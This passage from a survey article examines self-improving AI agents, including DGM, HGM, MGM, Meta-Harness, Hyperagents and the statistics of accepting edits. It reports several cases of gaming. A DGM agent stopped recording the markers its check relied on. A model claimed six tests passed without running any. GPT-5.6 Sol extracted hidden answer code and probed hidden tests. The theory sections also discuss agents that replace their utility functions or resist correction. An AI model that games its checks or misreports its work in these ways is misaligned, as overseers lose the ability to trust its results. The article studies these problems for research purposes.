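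2. The parent reads the logs of its own benchmark runs and proposes one new feature. If it kept damaging long files by rewriting them whole, for example, it might propose a tool that replaces only a chosen string.
3. The parent receives this proposal as a coding task and carries it out on its own code, which produces a child.
4. The child attempts 10 benchmark tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more. On SWE-bench Verified, a child that solves over 40% of those 60 tasks and ranks in the archive's top two attempts another 140.
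5. The child joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent.

This acceptance test is deliberately loose. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored below their parents, and a rule that kept only improvements would have discarded both.

After 80 iterations, the best agent's score on SWE-bench Verified had risen from 20.0% to 50.0%. On Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, it rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the 50 tasks that guided the search, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark. The gain was smaller on the full benchmark, as one would expect after choosing the best of many agents by their scores on a few tasks. The SWE-bench score may also be somewhat inflated, because it comes from tasks that the search had used.

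Zhang and colleagues tested two versions of the algorithm, each with one part removed. In the first, the original agent made every edit, so better coding skill never improved the editing. Scores rose early and then leveled off. The second version had no archive and always edited its latest working agent, so one bad edit made all later progress harder. The full DGM beat both versions on both benchmarks.

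Much of what the search found also helped other models. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet replaced the Claude 3.5 Sonnet used in the search, the original harness solved 19.0% of 200 SWE-bench tasks and the evolved one solved 59.5%. With o3-mini, the rate rose from 23.0% to 33.0%. The newer Claude model did no better than the older one in the original harness, so that harness was probably limiting both models, which would make it an easy baseline to improve on.

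Improvements transferred better from SWE-bench to Polyglot than in the other direction. The agent evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, almost as high as the agent evolved there. The agent evolved on Polyglot scored only 24.5% on SWE-bench, 4.5 points above the starting agent. Polyglot tasks mostly involve writing a solution in a single file, so selecting agents by their Polyglot scores may do little to improve how they navigate a large repository.

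A single SWE-bench run took about two weeks and, according to Zhang and colleagues, cost a significant amount in model access fees. If every child agent had passed the first check, the 60-task tests alone would have used 4,800 rollouts. Zhang and colleagues ran everything in isolated environments and report no harmful behavior in the evolved agents, although another variant of the DGM defeated its own check.

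These results date from 2025, and SWE-bench Verified has since lost much of its credibility. OpenAI published an audit of the benchmark in February 2026. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, leading models had seen some of the problems in training, and at least 59.4% of the 138 audited problems (82) had faulty tests that reject correct solutions. OpenAI had picked problems that models often fail, so the share among the benchmark's 500 problems may be much lower, but those 82 alone make up 16% of them. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, rated the benchmark "Flawed" in September 2026.

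Zhang and colleagues noted that SWE-bench was probably in the models' training data. Memorized fixes alone can't explain the rise from 20% to 50%, because the same model ran both the first and last agents. But the evolved agent makes several attempts at each task and picks the best, which could give the model more chances to reproduce a fix it has seen. The Polyglot result is better evidence, because that benchmark is less widely used and less likely to have shaped the models' later training.

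### Choosing the parent and the evidence

The DGM treats a high score as a sign that an agent will have good descendants. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, found that the two are only weakly related. Their system (HGM) instead rates an agent a by its clade, which consists of the agent and all its descendants:

rating(a) = successes in the clade / (successes + failures in the clade)

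Suppose agent A has solved 12 of 20 tasks and its descendants 10 of 40, while agent B has solved 8 of 20 and its descendants 28 of 40. A's own score is higher, but its clade's rating is 22/60, or 37%, compared with 36/60, or 60%, for B's. HGM is therefore more likely to edit B next. In tests, this rating had a correlation of 0.78 with the later success of an agent's line on SWE-bench Verified and 0.63 on Polyglot. The measures used by the DGM and by SICA, another agent that edits its own code, had correlations between 0.27 and 0.44.

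HGM also tests agents one task at a time, so it can drop an agent after a run of failures instead of testing it on the rest of a fixed set. To choose an agent, it randomly draws a success rate for each agent, consistent with that agent's results so far, and picks the agent with the highest draw. An agent with few results has a wide range of plausible rates, so it still has a chance of being picked.

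Wang and colleagues prove that a system could make the same decisions as a Gödel machine if it were given how good the best agent in each clade would eventually become. The theorem assumes that only the final agent matters, tests are repeatable and proofs use no resources. HGM only estimates that future performance from past results, so the theorem gives a reason to use the rating but doesn't guarantee that any particular edit helps.

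On 60 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, HGM's best agent scored 56.67% with 2.38 times fewer CPU-hours, while the DGM and SICA scored 53.33% and 50%, not necessarily in that order. HGM's lead over the better of the two is only two tasks, so the saving in computing is the more convincing result.

*Mendel Gödel Machine* (MGM; Liu, Liu et al., 2026) keeps HGM's way of choosing agents but changes what the agent reads before it edits itself. In HGM, the agent sees the record of one failed task. MGM can also show it two of its own attempts at different tasks, or its own attempt next to one by an agent from another lineage at the same task. When shown another agent's attempt, it has to work out what that agent did differently and build that into its own code. The comparisons use no extra environment samples because the records already exist.

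Comparing failures could help an agent find the faulty part of its harness. Suppose a failed task depends on six parts, one of which is faulty. An agent that picks one of them at random has a one-in-six chance of finding the fault. If a second failure has the same cause and the two tasks share only two parts, the chance rises to one in two. Liu and colleagues prove a general version of this result and run simulations in which MGM performs best, but the simulations assume that comparisons lead to better repairs. When they removed that assumption, MGM performed like HGM.

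The experiments with real agents are therefore more informative. Both systems used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a small open model, and had 24 edits and 200 evaluations, each on one task.

| Test | Starting agent | After HGM | After MGM |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, 60 tasks | 68.3% | 73.3% | 78.3% |
| Polyglot, 60 tasks | 50.8% | 77.9% | 93.2% |
| Polyglot agent on SWE-bench Pro | 16.7% | 13.3% | 26.7% |
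| Polyglot agent on SWE-bench Multilingual | 41.7% | 43.3% | 55.0% |
| SWE-bench Verified agent with DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 45.0% | 70.0% | 75.0% |

MGM had the best result in every row, and a test on all 225 Polyglot tasks gave a similar result. However, Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they ran few independent searches, and their ablation suggests that chance affects the scores. MGM without comparisons between lineages scored 74.6% on Polyglot, lower than HGM, although HGM makes no comparisons at all. On SWE-bench Verified, MGM's lead is three tasks.

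### Meta-Harness

MGM gives the editing agent at most two records, while *Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026) gives it the code, scores and full trajectories of every harness tried so far, saved as ordinary files. The editing agent, Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6, searches these files and writes new harnesses, each of which can change the prompts, the memory, the retrieval of past examples and the control code. Unlike the DGM, Meta-Harness improves other agents' harnesses, not its own.

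A typical run tries about 60 harnesses over 20 iterations and takes a few hours. Testing one harness can produce up to 10 million tokens of records, far more than a model can read at once, so the agent must choose which files to open. In one run, it read a median of 82 files per iteration, including about as many trajectories as code files.

On text classification, the median harness scored 50.0% when the agent could read the trajectories, compared with 34.6% when it saw only code and scores, and 34.9% when it saw code, scores and summaries written by a model. The summaries apparently left out what the agent needed to diagnose the failures.

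The best of 40 candidate harnesses for classification scored 48.6% on test data, compared with 40.9% for ACE, the playbook method. It also added less than a quarter as much text to the model's input as ACE did. On nine other datasets not used in the search, its lead over ACE was 2.9 points instead of 7.7.

For competition mathematics, the agent wrote 109 harnesses that look up similar solved problems. The one that Lee and colleagues chose raised the average score of five models on 200 new problems from 34.1% to 38.8%. Four of those models were not used in the search for a harness. But a standard keyword search over the same solved problems reached 37.5%, only 1.3 points less than the evolved harness.

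On TerminalBench-2, a set of 89 long command-line tasks, the evolved harness scored 76.4% with Opus 4.6. Terminus-KIRA, the human-written harness it was developed from, scored 74.7%. The best human-written entry on the leaderboard scored 81.8%, though Lee and colleagues couldn't reproduce that result. With the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, the evolved harness scored 37.6%, higher than every other listed agent. The search used the same 89 tasks as the final test. Lee and colleagues checked the code for answers copied from particular tasks, but this check can't rule out that the harness suits these 89 tasks better than others.

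### What the edits are

Most of the edits are ones a competent engineer would make after reading the logs. The DGM's agent learned to view a file by line numbers and to change it by replacing strings. It also learned to try a task several times, take earlier attempts into account and have a model choose the best result. Live-SWE-Agent, which Ren and colleagues describe, makes such changes during the task, mainly by adding tools.

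The TerminalBench-2 search shows how an agent can arrive at an edit. Its first two candidates each combined a bug fix with a new prompt that told the model to clean up after itself, and both scored about 6 points below the baseline. The agent noticed that both used the new prompt and blamed it for making the model delete files it still needed. It then tested the bug fixes alone, which scored only 1.1 points below the baseline. After three more candidates failed, the agent decided to leave the existing control code alone and only add information. The seventh candidate runs one command before the model starts and lists the available files, languages and tools in the first prompt, which saves the model a few steps of looking around. This change took about 80 lines of new code and produced the best candidate of the run.

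Some edits are less obvious. One classification harness has the model guess a label, retrieves five past examples with that label and five with other labels, and then has the model check its guess against them. The mathematics harness sorts problems into four groups and retrieves examples differently for each. It gives priority to hard problems as examples in combinatorics, while in geometry it mostly uses the closest matches without further selection.

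### How far the edits carry over

Most of these searches tune a harness to one benchmark. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (Xu, September 2026) uses five at once, covering command-line work, software issues, office documents, banking customer service and a simulated phone assistant. The agent starts with a 49-line harness that has a single tool. After each batch of 60 tasks, the same model in the same harness reads all the records and edits its own code. The search uses five batches, or 300 rollouts in total. Xu then tested the resulting harnesses on held-out tasks from the same benchmarks.

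| Model | 49-line harness | Evolved harness | Human-built harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 53.8% | 59.0% | 58.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (mean of three searches) | 55.7% | 60.6% | 59.6% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 53.2% | 55.1% | 54.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 46.5% | 37.2% | 54.8% |

The human-built harnesses are Claude Code for the GLM models and Codex for the GPT models. So three of the four models roughly matched the work of professional engineers, although the gain for GLM-5.3-Flash is within the margin of error. The agents couldn't look up existing harnesses online, but they may well have remembered some from training.

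On five benchmarks not used in the search, Sol's evolved harness beat the original 49-line harness by an average of 12.47 points and came within a point of Codex. Nearly all of this gain came from BrowseComp-Plus, which tests question answering over a large collection of documents. A careless query can print tens of millions of characters, and the original harness passed all of them to the model and crashed. The evolved harness truncates long outputs and scored 90%, up from 34%. The average gain on the other four benchmarks was 1.58 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

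An edit therefore carries over when the new tasks run into the problem it solves. Cutting long outputs, for example, helps only with tasks that produce them. All four models made this edit, and they also added time limits on commands and a way to shorten the history of a long task. Almost all of Sol's gain came from tasks that had previously crashed or run out of time. GLM-5.3 was the exception. More than half of its gain came from tasks it had previously answered incorrectly, so better harness code may sometimes help a model find the right answer as well as finish the task.

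Luna's result shows how an agent can misread its own records. Luna's first edit deleted old messages, including requests from the user, when the history grew too long. Tasks then took longer because the model had lost information it needed. Luna concluded that the model was repeating itself, and over the next three iterations it cut the history kept after each deletion from 480,000 characters to 48,000. The share of its runs that timed out rose from 6% at the start to 31% by the end.

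A model can also be too weak for the tasks themselves. In *Hierarchical Self-Improvement*, Zhou (2026) had DeepSeek-V4-Flash rewrite its own harness for several text-based games. The rewrites raised its progress by 15 to 39 percentage points on four moderately difficult games, but made no meaningful difference on NLE, a version of the very hard dungeon game NetHack.

Xu then gave Sol and GLM-5.3-Flash two more rounds on a new benchmark, Claw-Eval, mixing in some old tasks to guard against forgetting. Scores on Claw-Eval's image and video tasks rose by 10.42 points for Sol and 16.98 for GLM-5.3-Flash, mainly because the models changed how the harness handles images. But Sol's average on the five original benchmarks fell by 2.69 points. A rule Sol added in its last edit had made one category of phone-assistant tasks impossible, and the old tasks in that round happened to include none of that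 kind. The rule took effect because Xu's system accepts any new version that runs and stays within a limit on added code, without comparing its score with the previous version's.

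## Deciding which changes to keep, and how that decision is gamed

Most improvement loops, unlike Xu's, score several new versions of an agent and keep the best. A worthless version can get the highest score by luck. A version can also get it by reward hacking, which means raising the score without doing what the score was meant to measure. Testing on more tasks reduces the effect of luck but does little to prevent reward hacking, because a trick that works on 60 tasks will usually work on 1,000.

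### The best of fifty worthless changes

Suppose an agent solves half of all tasks of some kind, and a model proposes 50 edits to its prompt, none of which makes any difference. Each edited agent attempts its own random set of 60 tasks. The standard deviation of its score is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 60) ≈ 0.065, or 6.5 percentage points

If an agent solves 50% of tasks, and 50 edits that have no effect are each tested on 60 tasks, the best edit will appear to raise the success rate by about 14.5 points, to 64.5%. This is because the highest of 50 independent draws from a normal distribution is, on average, 2.25 standard deviations above the mean. On new tasks, the agent will still solve 50%. Testing each edit on 1,000 tasks shrinks the best apparent gain to about 3.6 points, but takes 50,000 rollouts instead of 3,000.

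Besides inflating the score, keeping the top-scoring edit can discard real improvements. If one of the 50 edits were a real improvement of 5 points, a worthless edit would usually beat it by chance. Proposing more edits makes this worse, though slowly. With 1,000 worthless edits, each tested on 60 tasks, the best apparent gain is about 21 points.

Luck can't explain all of the Darwin Gödel Machine's (DGM) rise from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench Verified. If all 80 of its new agents had stayed at a true success rate of 20%, the best score on 60 tasks would have been about 33%. But luck still inflates the scores somewhat, because an agent's score on 200 tasks includes the 60 that Zhang and colleagues used to pick it for further testing. If its score on those 60 was 10 points too high, its score on all 200 will still be about 3 points too high.

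### What the remedies cost

The simplest remedy is to test the winner again on fresh tasks. Measuring a success rate near 50% to within 5 percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes about 385 tasks, so a benchmark of 500 tasks is enough for only one such test. A retest can't recover a better candidate that the loop has already discarded.

Repeated runs reduce another source of noise, which is that the same agent may solve a task on one attempt and fail on the next. Suppose the agent has an 80% chance on half of the tasks and a 20% chance on the rest. Running each of 60 tasks four times instead of once reduces the standard deviation of its score from 6.5 points to 4.7. Using the same 240 rollouts on 240 different tasks would reduce it to 3.2, so repeated runs make most sense when tasks are scarce. Repeated runs help more when all 50 candidates attempt the same 60 tasks, because differences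 in task difficulty then cancel out. In this example, four runs per task reduce the largest apparent gain among worthless edits from 11.6 points to 5.8. However, the winner may still be an edit that happens to suit those tasks.

An error budget limits the chance of accepting any worthless change during the whole search. If the designers allow a 5% chance over 50 candidates, and split it equally, each worthless candidate can have at most a 0.1% chance of being accepted. In a fixed test of 60 tasks, a candidate would then have to beat the old success rate by about 20 percentage points, which would exclude nearly all real improvements.

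A sequential test uses fewer rollouts by updating the evidence after every task. To test for a rise in success rate from 50% to 60%, it keeps a running product that starts at 1 and is multiplied by 0.6/0.5 = 1.2 after each success and by 0.4/0.5 = 0.8 after each failure. It accepts the candidate if the product reaches 1,000 and drops it if the product falls to 0.1. A change that doesn't help has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of being accepted, no matter how long the test runs, and a real 10-point improvement has about a 10% chance of being dropped.

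On average, this test needs about 110 tasks to drop a worthless change and about 300 to reach a decision on a real improvement. A fixed test with similar error rates needs about 470 tasks for every candidate. Testing 50 worthless candidates therefore takes roughly 5,600 rollouts instead of 23,500. Detecting a 2-point improvement still takes about 25 times as many tasks as detecting a 10-point one. These figures assume that every task is a fresh random draw and that the designers know the old version's success rate exactly.

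A loop with no planned end can give candidate number i a share of 1/(i(i + 1)) of the budget, since these shares never add up to more than 1. The thousandth candidate would then need about two and a half times as much evidence, on a logarithmic scale, as one with a 0.1% share.

Another option is to accept changes provisionally. Ren and colleagues describe Schmidhuber's success-story algorithm, from the 1990s, which undoes an agent's changes to itself if they don't raise its long-term rate of reward. This avoids separate test runs, but the agent has to keep a bad change until it has collected enough reward data. That may be acceptable in a game but not when the agent handles customers' money.

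### When an agent enlarges what it can learn

These calculations assume a fixed set of candidates, but an agent that rewrites itself can widen the set it will consider later. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, prove when this invalidates a standard guarantee of learning.

In Wang and colleagues' simplest example, an agent sorts numbers between −1 and 1 into two classes according to the sign of a polynomial. A higher-degree polynomial can switch between the classes more often. If 20 training examples are labelled by coin toss, a polynomial of degree 19 can match all 20 labels but will predict new ones no better than chance. An agent that raises the degree whenever this improves the fit can reach degree 19 through steps that all look like progress. Wang and colleagues use the term "utility-learning tension" for this mismatch between what makes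 an edit attractive and what makes learning possible.

The VC dimension of a class of rules measures this kind of flexibility. It is the largest number of examples that the class can label in every possible way. For polynomials of degree d it is d + 1. If the VC dimension is finite, then some number of examples is enough, whatever the distribution of the data, to make it likely that the learned rule ĥ is nearly as good as the best rule in the class H:

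R(ĥ) ≤ min R(h) + ε, with probability at least 1 − δ

Here R is a rule's true error rate, the minimum is over all rules h in H, and ε and δ are as small as the designers choose. Learning theorists call this property distribution-free PAC ("probably approximately correct") learnability.

Wang and colleagues prove that the guarantee still holds if and only if the set of all rules an agent could ever reach through its own edits has a finite VC dimension. It is not enough for each version of the agent to have one. For example, the polynomials of any single degree have a finite VC dimension, but the polynomials of all degrees together do not.

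They also show how an agent can lose the guarantee. If its utility function rewards flexibility, and it can always find an edit that adds flexibility without worsening its fit to the current data, it will accept such edits forever. The reward for flexibility is a strong assumption. Without it, an agent with no cap on its flexibility can still lose the guarantee, but won't necessarily.

The remedy they propose, called Two-Gate, sets two conditions for an edit. The new class of rules must lie within a set that the designers fixed in advance, with a VC dimension of at most K. The new version must also beat the old one on separate validation data by a clear margin:

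new validation error ≤ old validation error − (2ε + τ)

In this rule, ε is the largest likely gap between validation error and true error for any rule in the capped set. It appears twice because validation error may be too high for the old version and too low for the new one. With high probability, every accepted edit then lowers the true error by at least τ, which limits how many edits the agent can accept. If the agent starts with an error of 50%, the best rule in the set has an error of 20%, and τ is 2 points, it can accept at most 15.

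A loop can reuse the same validation data for many edits because the margin covers every rule in the capped set at once, provided the designers choose the set and the thresholds before they look at the data. An appendix adds a stricter condition. If validation results also shape the proposed edits, as they would in a loop that studies its own benchmark failures, the loop needs fresh data or a special reuse procedure.

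This protection takes a lot of data. The gap ε is roughly proportional to √((K + log(1/δ)) / n), where n is the number of validation tasks. If the constant of proportionality is 1, K is 50 and δ is 5%, keeping ε at 5 points takes about 21,000 tasks. Even then, an edit has to improve the validation score by more than 10 points.

An agent that edits Python code would need far more validation tasks. It can in principle write any program, so its VC dimension has no cap unless its designers impose one, for example by limiting the length of the code it adds. A finite set of N programs has a VC dimension of at most log₂ N, so for a fixed model, all possible additions of up to 1,000 characters, at 7 bits each, have a VC dimension of at most about 7,000. By the same formula, that would take about 2.8 million validation tasks. Wang and colleagues say the main practical problem still to solve is finding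 better measures of capacity that stay valid when an agent changes several parts at once.

An agent that loses the guarantee may still learn. The guarantee has to hold for every possible distribution of data, and modern neural networks often learn well without one, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. Unlike real agents, theirs accept an edit only after proving that it raises their immediate utility. Their data also come from one fixed distribution, whereas real agents move to new projects and choose some of their own practice tasks. The safest conclusion for real agents is that a gain on a fixed set of tasks becomes weaker evidence as the range of possible edits grows.

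*Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) extends the argument to safety. Human feedback and similar corrections work only if an agent can still learn from them, but edits that improve performance could produce an agent that no longer generalizes from a limited number of corrections. This is inferred from the theorem, not observed in any agent, and losing a worst-case guarantee doesn't mean a particular correction will fail.

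Two-Gate also depends on the agent not altering the gates. Wang and colleagues point out that an agent that can edit its acceptance test may have an incentive to weaken it. Designers can make the test unchangeable, enforce it from outside the agent, or require that any edit to the test preserve the same cap. The last option leaves open what protects that requirement, and Wang and colleagues don't claim to have settled this.

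### An agent that disabled the check

Zhang and colleagues saw an agent defeat its acceptance test when they used the DGM to fix a fault in Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When given very long input, the model sometimes wrote out a tool call and its result as text without running the tool. In one case it reported that six software tests had passed when it had run none of them.

To detect imitated tool calls, the harness added markers to the record whenever a tool really ran. If the markers appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool call. Each agent attempted three SWE-bench tasks. It could earn up to 1 point per task for avoiding imitation and then up to 1 more for using tools in every model call. Zhang and colleagues hid the checking code from the agents and told them not to change the markers.

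Over 150 iterations, one agent reached an average score of 1.67 out of 2. Its lineage had improved the logging of tool use and tried remedies such as deleting invented tool results from the model's output. Another agent scored a perfect 2.0 after only two edits in its lineage. It had stopped recording the markers that the check looked for, so the original fault remained but went undetected.

The test had only three tasks, but a larger one would not have exposed this agent, because a disabled check gives a perfect score on any number of tasks. The DGM favors high scorers as parents, so the agent was also more likely to pass the change on. Agents gamed the check this way more often when they could read the checking code, so hiding it did help. But the check was still weak because it relied on records that the agent produced itself. Zhang and colleagues suggest exploring systems in which a part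 that the agent can't modify can evaluate and stop the rest.

The model may not have been trying to evade the check. Its edit broke an explicit instruction, but it replaced the markers with a more structured log format, which a programmer might do for innocent reasons. A change that disables the check gets the same score whether it was accidental or deliberate, so intent makes no difference to selection.

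### When cheating decides the result

In June, METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Sol had the highest rate of detected cheating of any public model METR had tested with its standard type of harness.

METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. It also used intermediate submissions to learn about a task's hidden tests. The estimated time horizon depends mostly on how METR scores such attempts.

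| How METR scores cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | not reported |

METR considers none of these figures a robust measurement. Scoring the cheating attempts as failures may understate Sol's ability, because it might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Scoring them as successes gives it credit for work it didn't do. Leaving them out removes all the data on several long tasks, which implies that Sol cheated in every attempt at them. METR concluded that Sol was not far beyond other leading models, based on the long-term trend and other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. OpenAI had the right to review the post before publication, but METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

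Sol wasn't improving itself in this evaluation. But if an acceptance test has the same weakness, it will select for cheating. Suppose the current version of an agent solves 50% of its tasks honestly and cheats on another 5%, while a new version solves 45% honestly and cheats on 20%. If the test counts undetected cheating as success and detects a share c of it, the new version's lead in points is

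[45 + 20(1 − c)] − [50 + 5(1 − c)] = 15(1 − c) − 5

With no detection, the worse agent wins by 10 points. The better agent wins only if the detector catches more than two thirds of the cheating. Even with a good detector, versions whose cheating it misses still have an advantage. METR raises the related concern that if later models show much less misbehavior, they may have learned to avoid detection.

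According to METR, prompts and the exact wording of the task can also affect how often a model cheats. A loop that only rewrites prompts could therefore increase cheating by accident and then keep the new prompt because it scores higher.

### Agents that could change their own goals

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) ask in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* when an agent would want to change its own goal. In their model, the agent can choose its next utility function as part of any action. A utility function rates each possible history from 0 to 1, and the agent maximizes the sum of these ratings, with each step discounted by a factor γ < 1 relative to the one before.

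Their example is a chess program that learns from rewards and discovers a bug. It can type a certain command instead of a move, which replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1. Suppose γ is 0.9, and the program's original utility function gives it an average of 0.6 per move if it keeps trying to win and 0.1 if it stops trying. The table shows how three types of agent would value the two choices, counting from the next move.

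| Type of agent | How it values the future | Keep the utility function | Replace it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | by whatever utility function it will have at the time | 6 | 10 |
| Ignorant | by its current utility function, assuming that its behavior won't change | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | by its current utility function, allowing for changes in its behavior | 6 | 1 |

The hedonistic agent replaces its utility function because doing so gives it the maximum possible value, 1/(1 − γ), or 10. Afterwards, it might care only about surviving to keep receiving that maximum, which could make it hard to stop, or it might not mind being shut down. The ignorant agent is indifferent to this change, so it may damage itself by accident. The realistic agent keeps its utility function because a version that didn't care about winning would play badly.

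Everitt and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent's first policy is optimal, every policy it later adopts will also choose optimally by the original utility function. A replacement that would act worse in some situation the agent might face has a lower expected value now, so the agent won't choose it. The agent may still make harmless changes, such as switching to faster code with the same behavior. Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, had argued that, under some usual assumptions, agents would not choose to modify their utility functions. His result showed only that at least one optimal policy makes no changes, while the newer theorem covers all optimal policies.

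The theorem assumes a perfectly rational agent that knows exactly how each action would modify it. It also doesn't show that preserving a goal is desirable. If the designers made a mistake in the utility function, a realistic agent would resist their attempts to correct it. If they meant the utility function to change as the agent learned more, the agent would want to stop learning. The theorem doesn't rule out tampering with the evidence either. A realistic chess program would keep its goal of earning reward, but it might still alter the chess software to report a win after every move.

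### Agents selected by benchmark score

An agent in the DGM differs from all three types because it has no explicit utility function and does not calculate the long-term value of an edit. A language model proposes the edits, and a fixed program selects the parents. Everitt and colleagues' theorem describes what an ideal planner would choose, and neither the model nor the program is one.

Selection can still produce results like those of a hedonistic agent. The program scores each version after the edit, so if an edit can influence the scoring, the program will favor edits that inflate the score. This can happen even if no part of the system has a high score as its goal. The agent that stopped recording the markers is more like the chess program that tampers with the evidence, because the scoring rule stayed the same while the records it used changed. The theorem does not rule out that behavior,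 even in a perfectly rational agent.

If the agent can't alter the scoring rule or the scoring records, the selection program scores every version by the original standard, as a realistic agent would. But the score reflects only the tasks a version attempted, whereas a realistic agent considers everything its modified self might do later. Even a score comparison could have missed the rule that broke some phone-assistant tasks in Xu's experiment, because that round didn't test them.

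Everitt and colleagues also measure success by the original utility function and assume that it captures what the designers want. A benchmark score captures only part of what they want, so an agent could preserve the goal of scoring well and still behave badly. Their result would apply more directly to a model that had stable goals of its own and could foresee how an edit would affect them. Such a model would have a reason to avoid edits that changed its goals, even if they raised its score.

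## Whether an agent gets better at improving itself

An agent can improve for many rounds without getting better at improving itself. A fixed procedure that keeps finding useful edits will raise the score, but the gains compound only if earlier improvements make later ones larger. Good's intelligence explosion depends on this compounding.

### Repeated gains and compounding gains

Suppose the first round of self-improvement adds 10 points to an agent's score, and each later round adds q times as much as the round before. After n rounds, the total gain is

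10 × (1 − qⁿ) / (1 − q)

or simply 10n if q is 1. On a scale with no maximum, the totals are:

| Ratio q | After 3 rounds | After 10 rounds | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 24.4 | 44.6 | approaches 50 |
| 1 | 30 | 100 | grows by 10 points per round |
| 1.2 | 36.4 | 259.6 | accelerates |

An agent with a ratio of 0.8 still improves in every round, so a rising score doesn't show that gains are compounding. A few rounds also aren't enough to determine the ratio. The three agents gain 8, 10 and 12 points in the second round, but the standard deviation of a measured gain is about 9 points if each score comes from a separate set of 60 tasks and success rates are near 50%.

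Even a precisely measured ratio doesn't show whether the improver, the part of the system that proposes changes, has become better. Gains can shrink because the agent is close to a perfect score, or grow because a fixed improver has reached a version of the agent that is easy to improve. Chen and colleagues, in their census of 114 studies, describe two hypothetical agents that both score zero. Any improver adds 0.1 to the first agent's score and 0.8 to the second's. If researchers observe an early improver only on the first agent and a later one only on the second, the later improver looks far better, although both improvers are equally good.

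A swap test avoids this problem. Researchers give the earlier and later improvers identical copies of one agent and the same budget, then compare the resulting agents on separate tasks. Few studies include one. In MetaRSI, the updated improver added 7.2 points and the original added 4.9, while in STOP the results were mixed. A single swap test can show that an improver got better once, but showing compounding would take a series of tests in which the improver's gains keep growing.

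Of the 26 studies in the census that claim a better improver, 7 compare a run in which the improver can change with a run in which it can't. This comparison shows whether letting the improver change improves results over a whole run. However, the two improvers soon work on different agents, so the comparison doesn't isolate how good each improver is.

### Hyperagents

In the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM), a fixed, human-written step turns the logs of past runs into an instruction for the next edit. Selecting for coding skill also makes the agent better at editing its own code, but selecting for skill at poetry wouldn't.

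*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) makes the improvement procedure editable too. A hyperagent is one Python program with two parts. The task agent does the task, and the meta agent reads the code and results of earlier versions and edits any part of the program, including itself. At the start, the task agent makes a single call to a language model, and the meta agent's prompt is just an instruction to modify any part of the code. As in the DGM, an archive keeps earlier versions as possible parents.

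The hyperagent can't change the model's weights, the tasks, the scoring or the number of iterations. In the main experiments, it also can't change the rule for choosing parents. Zhang and colleagues kept these parts fixed for safety, to prevent the agent from gaming its evaluation, and to keep runs comparable.

They tested the system on three kinds of task. The coding test was Polyglot. For paper review, the agent predicted whether a machine-learning conference had accepted a paper. For robotics, it wrote a reward function that was used to train a simulated four-legged robot. The table gives median scores over five runs, except for the DGM's coding score, which comes from the earlier DGM study.

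| Final test | Initial agent | Hyperagents | Same system with a fixed meta agent | DGM adapted to the task by hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 8.4% | 26.7% | not reported | 30.7% |
| Paper review | 0% | 71.0% | 0% | 59.0% |
| Robot reward design (task score) | 0.060 | 0.372 | 0.213 | 0.348 |

The rise from 0% to 71.0% in paper review overstates the gain. The initial agent scored zero because it gave its answers in the wrong format, and a coin toss would score about 50%. An existing human-designed reviewer scored 63.0%, which is within the 95% confidence interval for Hyperagents (59% to 75%). The differences between Hyperagents and the hand-adapted DGM were also not statistically significant. Hyperagents did about as well as the DGM without anyone adapting it to each task, which is the more convincing result.

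In robotics, the agents practiced making a robot walk forward, and the final test was making it raise its body as high as possible. Hyperagents almost always produced rewards that taught the robot to jump, while the hand-adapted DGM often produced rewards that only taught it to stand tall.

### Transfer to grading mathematics

Zhang and colleagues tested whether the meta agents had learned something general by moving hyperagents from the paper-review and robotics runs to a new task, grading solutions to Olympiad-level mathematics problems. For 50 iterations, the meta agent could produce new task agents but could not change itself.

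| Transferred from earlier runs | Median gain in grading accuracy | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 points | 0 to 13 |
| Task agent only | 10 points | 0 to 56 |
| Meta agent only | 62 points | 55 to 66 |
| Both | 63 points | 54 to 63 |

Chen and colleagues did not count an earlier version of this experiment as a swap test, because it moved the task agent and the meta agent together. The November revision of *Hyperagents* reports results for each part separately. Comparing the first and third rows is effectively a swap test, since the old and new meta agents start from the same task agent and get the same number of iterations. The result is good evidence that the meta agent had become better at making improvements.

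During the earlier runs, the meta agents had added tools for tracking scores and storing notes. According to one note, the latest version accepted 94% of papers and its accuracy had fallen to 52%, compared with 61% for an earlier version, because the previous edit had overcorrected. The next edit set clearer criteria for rejection. Such methods could help with almost any task, which may explain why they transferred.

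The size of the gain is harder to interpret. The starting agents again scored zero because their output was in the wrong format. There are four possible grades, so random guesses in the right format would score about 25%. Some of the 62 points therefore came from fixing the format, which the initial meta agent usually failed to do in 50 iterations. The new meta agent may be much better at basic debugging without being much better at finding difficult improvements.

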